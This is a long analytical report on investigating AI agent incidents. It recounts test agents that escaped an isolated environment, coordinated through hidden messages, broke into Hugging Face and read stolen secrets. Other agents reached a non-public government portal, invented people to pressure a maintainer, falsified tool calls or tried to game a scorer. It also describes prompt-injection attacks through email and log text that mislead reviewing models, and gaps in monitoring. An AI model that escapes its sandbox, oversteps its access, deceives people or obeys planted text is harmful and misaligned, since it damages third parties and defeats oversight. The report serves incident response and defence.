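The agents took 4,914 actions, 28% of the total, in the first two days, before they entered production. Most of that activity took place on other people's computers, so Hugging Face's own logs would probably have shown little of it. The sandbox log recorded the commands an agent tried, but the platform's server logs were needed to show whether they worked.

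On 16 July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected any customer data. By 27 July, the reconstruction allowed it to tell users that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the test the agents were taking, and operational data about search queries, but no other customer content or records.

Even with this much evidence, the two companies' timelines don't quite match. Dubach reports that the first command Hugging Face recovered that ran with full control of an outside sandbox was from 04:01 on 9 July. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran code on the rented sandbox at 08:30 and first gained full control of it at 11:34. If these entries describe the same machine, as they seem to, either one company had evidence the other lacked or the two used different standards for confirming an event. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main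 story, but an investigator with only one timeline would have no reason to suspect it.

### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face ran language models over the 17,000 log entries to build a timeline, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. By its own estimate, this took hours instead of days.

It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' interfaces. The work required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. These filters rely mainly on the text, and attack code looks much the same whether the sender is carrying out an attack or investigating one.

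Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and used it on its own computers. This also meant that none of the many stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators, studying what the agents had done. Cyber filters got in their way too, until OpenAI gave them access to its GPT-5.6 Sol model with the filters off (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A company in the middle of an incident can't count on that cooperation from its provider.

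Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and adds that it isn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that response tools will accept real attack material. A provider could also approve security teams in advance for unfiltered access. That would prevent the refusals, but the credentials would still be sent outside the organization.

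### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI traces the incident to April in its own technical report. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to find and exploit software weaknesses, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and used that service to reach the internet.

The agents had also been leaving each other messages in the package service since May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent doing this, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

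OpenAI had an alert and a correct explanation for it two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, but did not act on them. A week later, the agents' traffic overloaded the package service and caused an outage, which led to a second alert on 5 July. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and reported it to the supplier.

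Those repairs to the software were sensible, but they closed only one route. The agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to look for ways around them. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI's report admits that the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the importance of the messages between agents.

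Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach, because the attack on Hugging Face came from runs that began on 7 July or later and used a different flaw. But after stopping it, someone would have had to decide whether it was safe to start again. OpenAI has since reversed the default, so the people it alerts are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

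The third alert, for unusual use of accounts inside OpenAI, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, after Hugging Face had dealt with its intruder. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's credential stores, including some belonging to the monitoring tool.

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. After reading the public notice of 16 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder had taken them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls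 this his favourite detail of the affair.

Hugging Face's evidence also contained the network name of OpenAI's package service and the outside storage account that the agents had used. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and they connected the two parts by matching a few names and credentials. A trace identifier, which joins the logs of cooperating systems, would not have helped, because an intruder has no reason to pass one along.

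### The Medicare portal

The agent that reached Medicare's files was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal OpenAI test. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Canberra), it accessed non-public parts of a statistics portal. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no individual private or financial data.

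No government system is known to have raised an alert. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying the investigation would look at why they had missed it. OpenAI found the evidence when it reviewed past activity for signs that its models had misbehaved. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on documents tabled in parliament, reports that internal notes mentioned the access by 12 August, 55 days after the event.

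OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the government. On 10 September it emailed a public mailbox for reporting security problems, and officials saw the email the next day. OpenAI attributed the delay to validating and investigating the facts. Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

Some checking was reasonable, since a company should be fairly sure before telling a government that it has broken into a health system. But the company could have sent a provisional warning first. Hugging Face published its notice about three days after cutting off its intruder, when it still didn't know which model was responsible or whether the intruder had taken customer data.

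The delay also matters because logs may be deleted before anyone checks them. By 10 September the access was 84 days old. An organisation in the government's position that kept its web logs for 60 days would no longer have the records it needed to check OpenAI's account of what the agent had read. OpenAI could find the access in August only because it still had records from June.

OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of its models accessing patient records. An agent's session log is good evidence for such a claim because it contains what the tools returned. Investigators would still want to know how many sessions the review covered, especially because OpenAI found activity involving several Australian government sites and services.

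### Contained within an hour

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the quickest response of the four. The institute was running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure what the models could do at their best, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, so no agent had to escape from anything. As with the fetch in the contract renewal, the problem was unauthorized use of a permitted connection.

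On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's transcript within minutes. They found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped all related tests, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

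The hour is impressive, but it is measured from the alert, which came three days after the behaviour began on 25 July. The alert also depended on the agent happening to use Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. An agent that contacted the same people over an ordinary connection might not have stood out, because the monitoring was general and not built to watch the test.

The alert concerned one machine, but the institute then reviewed the transcripts of every run, using automated scans and expert reading. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* puts the total at more than 212,000 messages, or about 1,700 a run. The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented several people and used them to press a project's maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

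The review also found links between runs that were supposed to be independent. One agent had left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. A log of the later session alone would show an agent using an account, but not where the account came from.

AISI's team stopped everything partly because it had starker evidence than OpenAI's on-call staff, who had let a run continue a month earlier. AISI's staff found an attack on a public project, while the June alert at OpenAI concerned scanning inside a test environment by agents whose job was to attack software. AISI could also learn from the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI had disclosed only a week before. The institute still needed someone with the authority to halt a set of tests and a quick way to do it. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders halt tests by type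 of agent or task.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Many companies had connected the Drift chatbot to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Drift held access tokens that let it look up and update sales contacts there. Google's threat intelligence team reported in August 2025 that attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. The attackers then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. They deleted their query jobs, but the underlying logs remained intact, and Google told affected companies to examine them.

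Cloudflare, which provides internet security and hosting services, published a timeline of its intrusion, rebuilt from logs. The timeline starts with a probe on 9 August. The attackers got into Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how it was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the job they had used to copy it.

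Salesloft, working with Salesforce, revoked the tokens on 20 August. Cloudflare began its response on 23 August, when the two companies warned it. The attackers had already lost access by then, so the remaining task was to find out what they had taken. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own access tokens, which customers or staff had included in support cases. It replaced them all, reported no sign of misuse, and notified customers on 2 September.

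Even a complete log of the chatbot's sessions would have contained none of this activity, because the chatbot didn't make the requests. Only Salesforce's records showed them, under a connection that Cloudflare had approved. The useful clues were changes in that connection's behavior, such as a bulk export from an integration that normally handled individual conversations. SANS Internet Storm Center also recommends monitoring for such changes after the Hugging Face case, an intrusion that likewise relied heavily on stolen service credentials.

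A session log could still help detect the use of a stolen token. If a thief used the renewal assistant's database token, the database would log a query with no matching tool call in the assistant's session log, and software that compared the two logs every few minutes could flag the query. But when an outside supplier runs the agent, as Salesloft ran Drift, the customer usually has only one of the two logs.

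### What the agents' own records added

Ordinary security monitoring raised every alert that came in time to stop anything. The alerts came from server telemetry at Hugging Face, network scanning and odd account activity at OpenAI, and outgoing traffic at AISI. Session records led to a discovery only in the Medicare case, eight weeks late.

That isn't strong evidence against monitoring sessions, since nobody seems to have been properly trying. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work, and AISI wasn't monitoring its tests as they ran. Both are now adding session monitoring. OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI worked this out afterwards, knowing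 what to look for, and its report gives no false-positive rate. The ExploitGym experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a low rate could overwhelm the team with alerts.

Session records helped a great deal in reconstructing the attack. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with over 70,000 messages and files. They used these to establish that about 1,200 agents had used the board and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face's server logs could show thousands of actions, but not how many agents were behind them or how the agents had divided the work.

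Wijk and colleagues also conclude from the transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the motive in similar terms. Many agents had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, and they had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. A server log would look much the same under either explanation, but the difference matters to a victim trying to work out which files the intruder was after.

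Text that a model writes while it works is better evidence of its reasons than a later explanation, though it doesn't directly show what caused an action. This text showed that agents often recognised the attack as outside their assigned task and joined anyway.

The investigators had two kinds of record, so they could also test how complete each was. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of it, because many transcripts had small pieces missing.

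The transcripts gave start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI considered it infeasible to recover those in the time available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A timestamp on every tool call would have taken little storage and made the estimates unnecessary. Around 7% of the transcripts also contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified, in what appeared to be small experiments.

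Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits and filled over a thousand pages. The model made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, such as reporting nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

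The reviewing model's output also tended to reflect the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The reviewing model didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy review the case, its output suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

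## What a session log cannot show

After an incident, few organisations will have as much evidence as OpenAI's outside investigators had. An organisation's logs may be incomplete or held by another company, and even a complete log leaves some questions about an agent unanswered.

### Files missing from Copilot's log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file to answer a question without the audit log listing that file. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he was trying to produce audit entries to test a product when he found they were unreliable. The gap could therefore arise by accident, although a dishonest employee could also have caused it on purpose.

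Korman reported the problem at once. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical", so it didn't assign a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to inform customers. Korman accepts that withholding the number followed Microsoft's policy, but he objects to leaving customers uninformed, because some companies rely on the audit log to meet legal duties.

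heise online's *AI assistant* also criticised Microsoft, pointing out that Michael Bargury, who founded an AI start-up, had shown the same fault at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. If so, the gap lasted about a year. The article's headline claims that Copilot "falsified" the logs, which is too strong, since the entries omitted files and didn't invent any. Korman's own claim that any company using Copilot before 18 August probably has an incomplete log is plausible, but nobody has published a count.

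No later fix can restore those entries. For the affected period, an administrator who searches the log for a file and finds nothing can't conclude that Copilot never opened it.

Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix and found the files listed again, but the best remedy is to compare records that different software produced. The article names two other sources for the same interactions, the compliance records in each user's mailbox and a programming interface that returns the interaction history. If one source lists a file and another doesn't, something is wrong. But all three come from Microsoft, so a fault in how Copilot reports its activity might affect them all. The ordinary file-access log wouldn't have helped, because Microsoft deliberately records Copilot's access to a file as a Copilot interaction, not as the user opening the file.

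### Changes that Copilot Studio didn't record

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes a second gap, in the record of changes to the agents themselves. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Microsoft publishes a list of administrative actions that Copilot Studio should log by default. In late August 2025, Knowles carried out several of them on a test agent, waited 24 hours for the log entries to arrive, and checked them against the list. Four kinds of change were missing: how users sign in to the agent, whether it logs conversations, who can use it, and the publication of a new version.

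Someone with permission to edit an agent could therefore have opened it to anonymous users and switched off its conversation log, and the company would have had no record of either change. Anonymous use also doesn't produce a Copilot interaction record.

Knowles dates the gap from at least 29 August to 25 September. Datadog reported it on 2 September, and Microsoft rated it "important" and repaired the logging by 5 October. Datadog tested the logging in mid-October and found all four kinds of entry. By November, the entries for sign-in and conversation logging were missing again. Microsoft prepared another fix, after which one of the two appeared some of the time. In March 2026, Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault.

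Any company can repeat this kind of test. Once a week, someone can make a harmless change to a test agent, or have the assistant open a marked file, and check that the right log entry arrives. Catching an intermittent fault may take several tests. If the software records a change only half the time, a single test will miss the fault half the time, but five tests will all miss it only about 3% of the time.

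For the period of the gap, Knowles recommends the sign-in logs and the records of calls to Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach Microsoft's services. These sources show who was working in Copilot Studio but not what they changed. An investigator could use them to narrow the search to a few people, then compare the agent's current settings with an older copy, if the company kept one.

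### A leak from the provider's own cloud

Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstrates an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Researchers at the security firm connected Deep Research to a Gmail account and the web, then sent the account an email with hidden instructions. These led the agent to send an employee's name and address to a server the researchers controlled.

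The result resembles call 5 in the contract renewal, but the request came from a different place. In EchoLeak, the software that displayed Copilot's answer contacted the outside address, so a company that logged its outgoing traffic might have recorded the request. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request, so the customer's web gateway and the monitoring on its employees' computers could record only that someone was using ChatGPT. Nothing appeared on the user's screen.

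Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reported the fix. After the fix, ChatGPT would open web addresses only exactly as it had found them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, Radware's Zvika Babo then bypassed this restriction with addresses the attacker had supplied. He reported the new flaw in September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. Meta's suggested rule for agents is stricter because it also requires addresses to come from a trusted source. A customer with only its own network logs couldn't have checked whether either fix worked.

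The provider can help most by sharing its records. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced an interface that gives business customers a transcript of each session with the company's agents for office work and coding. The transcript includes prompts, responses and the content of web and MCP tool calls, so an investigator could search it for an unfamiliar address. Anthropic says this "closes a gap", but the trial version excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through the clouds of Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

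A customer also has to turn on recording beforehand. Anthropic warns in its training material that the interface captures transcripts from employees' own computers only while it is on, and that nobody can add earlier transcripts later.

These transcripts still come from the company whose service is under investigation, and the Copilot case shows that a provider's log can be incomplete without the provider telling anyone. Sending the agent's web requests through the customer's own gateway would produce an independent record, but a hosted product may not allow this. Radware recommends software that continuously compares an agent's actions with what the user wanted, and was inviting companies to test such a product at the time. But for an agent like Deep Research, only the provider can run that check before the data leaves.

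### An espionage campaign in ordinary-looking pieces

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group that it named GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

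The group's software divided the work into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. It kept track of the whole operation itself and combined the results of many sessions. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Someone reviewing a single session might have found a routine task with a reasonable explanation.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic spent ten days working out the full extent of the campaign. Some of the evidence appeared only in totals. The accounts made thousands of requests, at several operations a second, faster than a person could type. They also sent the model far more data than it wrote in reply, which suggested that it was analysing stolen material. Neither measure requires anyone to read the sessions. Anthropic hasn't published the threshold that triggered detection,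 so outsiders can't judge how often genuine security testing would trigger it too.

The same problem can arise on a much smaller scale. An alert for sessions that send more than 500 characters to an unapproved address after opening a confidential file would catch call 5. If the same text were split across four sessions, each would send just under 300 characters and none would trigger the alert. Adding up the week's traffic to each address would reveal the pattern, but it would also flag any unapproved site that many employees use.

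In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated the computer systems of a very large company to measure how much linking evidence helps detect attacks. He gave detection software the same warning signals with and without links between the people, devices and services involved, and allowed ten false alerts a day in both cases. The links raised the share of attacks found from 62% to 81% among the 121 that crossed several layers of the systems, or about 23 more attacks. For attacks within one layer, the share rose only from 63% to 66%.

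This experiment supports linking AI sessions only by analogy, because its attacks crossed systems rather than separate sessions. The simulation also favoured linking because every layer kept a log and every identifier was available. When Canale tried his methods on a real log from a single source, they found the planted intrusion within a workable number of false alerts only once. With linking, analysts also had to open about twice as many case files for each attack detected.

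Reconstructing a campaign also requires someone to have all the records. Anthropic could link sessions on its own service, but it notes that it can see only the use of Claude. Each victim had records of its own network but none of the sessions. If a group divided its work between three AI providers, no provider could reconstruct the whole campaign from its own logs.

### Paraphrased data

A log can show that an agent read a contract at 09:14 and sent a message at 09:20. It can't reliably show whether the message contains anything from the contract, because the model may have paraphrased the terms. Searching for copied phrases or comparing digests won't detect a paraphrase.

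An investigator can instead look for unusual facts. Suppose the message and the contract both give a notice period of 75 days, a maximum price rise of 3.5% and a renewal date of 14 November. If each detail would appear by chance in one message out of fifty, independently of the others, all three would appear together in one message out of 125,000. The match is strong evidence that the information came from the contract, but not that the agent took it from there in this session. The manager might have typed the terms herself, or the customer might have quoted them in an email. A vaguer message, such as "they are tied in until the winter", contains almost no specific details to compare with the contract.

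The reason for an action is even harder to establish. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, by two Google employees (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), reviews how well people and software can trace failures from ordinary logs. On one benchmark of failed tasks by teams of agents, the best of the first three methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2% of cases. Logs also often leave out relevant facts. When other researchers replayed existing records of agents' work through a monitoring program, the records rarely included users' approvals and never included times.

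Even the exact text that the application sent to the model may not explain the model's decision. The server that runs a model can keep intermediate results from earlier text in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. If the application cancels a step and removes its text from the conversation, those results may remain. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which leftover results changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the deleted text was absent from the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. They expect the problem mainly in services that keep a model's working state from one turn to the next.

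Shah and Kathrotia propose recording each transfer of information inside the agent, not just its tool calls. The software would write an entry whenever text enters the context, when compaction shortens it, when the agent saves a memory, and when it acts. For the renewal, two of the entries might look like this:

```text
COMPACTION
  from:  message 8841, contract 207, 40 contact records
  to:    summary 12
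  label: untrusted, secret

ACTION
  from:  summary 12, manager's request
  to:    message to customer
  label: untrusted, secret
```

An investigator could follow the message back to the contract even if the two share no words. But the entries identify only the sources that could have contributed. The summary drew on 42 items, and a message that says "On Friday" has the same recorded sources as one that reveals the prices. The entries are more useful for ruling sources out. If the contract isn't listed, it didn't influence the message through any route that the software tracks.

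The records are most valuable where text gets rewritten. Another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite found that, in 48 of 49 pairings of memory system and model, the system kept a claim but lost the restrictions attached to its source. A stranger's suggestion can then look like company policy. Keeping a label with each memory prevented the resulting unauthorised actions.

They tested their own design on 240 runs with deliberately introduced faults and report that it located causes and caught violations that logs containing only tool calls had missed. Because they chose both the faults and what to record, this is only early evidence that the design would work on unanticipated failures.

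### An alert after the data has left

In the renewal, 18 seconds pass between the mailbox search and the request that leaks part of the contract. Entries often take longer than that to reach the log. When Knowles tested Copilot Studio, only two kinds of action had appeared in the log after 30 minutes, and she waited the standard 24 hours before treating the others as missing. An agent that performs two operations a second can complete 3,600 in those 30 minutes.

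In Canale's simulation, a language model took between 0.9 and 6.1 seconds to assess an alert. Even an instant alert about call 5 would be too late, because the request itself discloses the information.

Software could give an earlier warning by watching for the dangerous combination of data. In the renewal, that combination is in the context 11 seconds before call 5, which is enough time for software to pause the session but too little for a person. However, most sessions in that state are harmless, and in this example the assistant reaches it whenever it reads a customer's email and then the contract. Pausing every such session would interrupt the same work that strict information-flow labels interrupt.

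A company can also hold outgoing actions for a while before they take effect. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which holding actions and checking them before release reduced irreversible mistakes. This works fairly well for email, because customers rarely notice a ten-minute delay, but badly for web requests, because the agent usually needs the page before it can continue.

A late alert is still useful if responding to it can make the stolen information useless. Cloudflare learned about the Drift intrusion after the attackers had finished, but it could still replace the access tokens they had copied. It can't make the contents of a customer's support case secret again, and the manager's company can't do that for prices a competitor has seen. For such data, a check that blocks the request is more useful than a log, even if the check is sometimes wrong.

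### The log as a second copy of the data

A log detailed enough to answer these questions contains passages from emails, contracts and customer records, along with whatever employees typed. A thief could find in one place material that the company keeps in ten systems. The log also conflicts with data minimisation, the principle in data protection law that an organisation should collect and keep no more personal data than its purpose requires.

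According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, current versions of its desktop application protect privacy by default, leaving out prompts, responses and tool inputs unless an administrator turns them on. For the renewal, the log would show that tools ran, when, and whether they succeeded, but not the address that the agent fetched or the text in it. For tools connected through MCP, even the server and tool names are optional details.

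This also makes monitoring less effective, as Zavrak's tests of attack detectors showed. Metadata can still contain personal information. Cowork's events always include users' email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect, and a folder might be called "Redundancies 2026". The events also include error messages, which Anthropic warns can repeat part of the failed request.

A detailed log also creates legal exposure. Office 365 for IT Pros reports the law firm Redgrave's concern that if the log shows Copilot opened files for an employee, even briefly during a search, the other side in a lawsuit may argue that those files are relevant and demand them.

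Companies have several ways to limit what a log reveals, and each takes something away from an investigator.

| Measure | What it protects | What an investigator loses in the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Record metadata only | The text of prompts, emails and files | The outside address and the contract terms in it |
| Delete entries after 30 days | Everything older than that | The source of a memory planted in March and used in June |
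| Redact names and prices | Personal and commercial details | The details that would link a reworded message to the contract |
| Restrict access to the full text | The text, from most administrators | Time, while someone finds a person who may open it |

Short retention is the riskiest of these when nobody notices a problem for weeks, as in the Medicare case. For agents with memory, Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the history behind a memory as long as the memory itself, which could mean years for a note that an assistant keeps using. The company could instead delete old memories when it deletes their sources, but the assistant would then forget its users' preferences.

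Redaction works better if the software replaces each name with the same code every time. An investigator can then tell that three sessions involved the same customer without knowing who the customer is. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for values such as identifiers. These hashes are computed with a secret key, so a thief who has the log but not the key can't recover a phone number by hashing every possible number, as he could with ordinary hashes. An investigator with the key can still check whether a particular number appears, but has to know which number to look for.

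Restricting access probably hinders an investigator least, because the evidence survives. A reasonable arrangement would keep metadata for a year and the full text for about three months in a separate encrypted store that two people would have to open together. An alert would stop the deletion of any session it concerned. The company should have someone available at weekends, when Hugging Face's intruder was most active, and log who reads the store. Even so, if an attack produced no alert for four months, only its metadata would remain.

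### Planted text in the log

When companies give their logs to language models to review, the models may read text that an attacker wrote. Attackers can easily put text in a log, because web servers log the addresses that visitors request and cloud storage logs the names that users give their files. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that a provider that records these names exactly also passes an attacker's words to every program that reads the log. In the renewal, a full log includes the stranger's email, so a model that reviews the session reads the same passage that misled the assistant.

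Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how misleading text in log records affects GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. They generated records of attacks, added the text to fields that an outsider could control, and asked the model to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never changed a classification, but false claims of authority led the model to call 68% of the malicious records harmless when it had no defences.

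Summaries were the most vulnerable. Text that imitated the structure of a log distorted 96% of them without defences and 38% with the strongest defence. The model usually left the attack out or described it more mildly rather than calling it harmless, so a company that checked only for wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. Across all the tests, the attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with the best one.

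The danger grows if the model can also act on what it reads. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models cloud logs containing planted commands, along with tools that intercepted the models' commands instead of executing them. When the instructions invited the models to investigate and fix problems, Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Sonnet still issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, though it noticed planted text in 71.9%. When the models were told only to investigate, four never complied and another three complied in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still complied in 30.0%.

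Google's filter detected none of the 32 texts planted in logs and Microsoft's detected one, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. Shah recommends giving a model that reads logs read-only tools and requiring a person to approve any change. This prevents damage to the company's systems, but the model can still write a misleading summary.

Canale tested newer models and found a similar pattern. Planted instructions made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dismiss one attack and Gemini 4 none. Plausible explanations, such as a note that an engineering team had authorised the activity, worked better. In these tests, another model wrote the explanations and could try again after learning the verdict. Flash-Lite dismissed 19 of 46 attacks with no planted text, and the attacking model got it to dismiss 56% of the rest within eight attempts. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 with no planted text, and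 the attacking model got it to dismiss 17% of the rest. Such explanations are hard to filter out because they aren't instructions and because engineers sometimes do authorise the work.

One defence is to keep the attacker's text from influencing the decision. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends separating the fields the cloud provider fills in from those a client supplies, and using only the provider's fields to link events. The model can still receive the client's text, but shortened and clearly marked as data. In the renewal, the fields filled in by the company's own software would show that the assistant opened an outside email, then a confidential contract, and then sent 1,150 characters to an unapproved site. These entries would justify an investigation, however persuasive the email was.

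Another approach is to limit what the model may decide. When Canale let the models dismiss alerts freely, they dismissed about 90% of the false ones, but they also dismissed every alert for 31 to 44% of the detected attacks. He then added a fixed policy that sent any alert above a certain risk score straight to a person and let the model dismiss the others only if it stated high confidence. He also improved the detection software that supplied the alerts. In three simulations with these changes, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached a person whatever the model decided, and Gemini 4 missed none of the remaining 25, though it missed four in three further simulations.

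The policy depends on those risk scores, which come from rules written for known attacks. The complete system found only 14 of 81 attacks of the kinds that Canale had kept out of the tuning.
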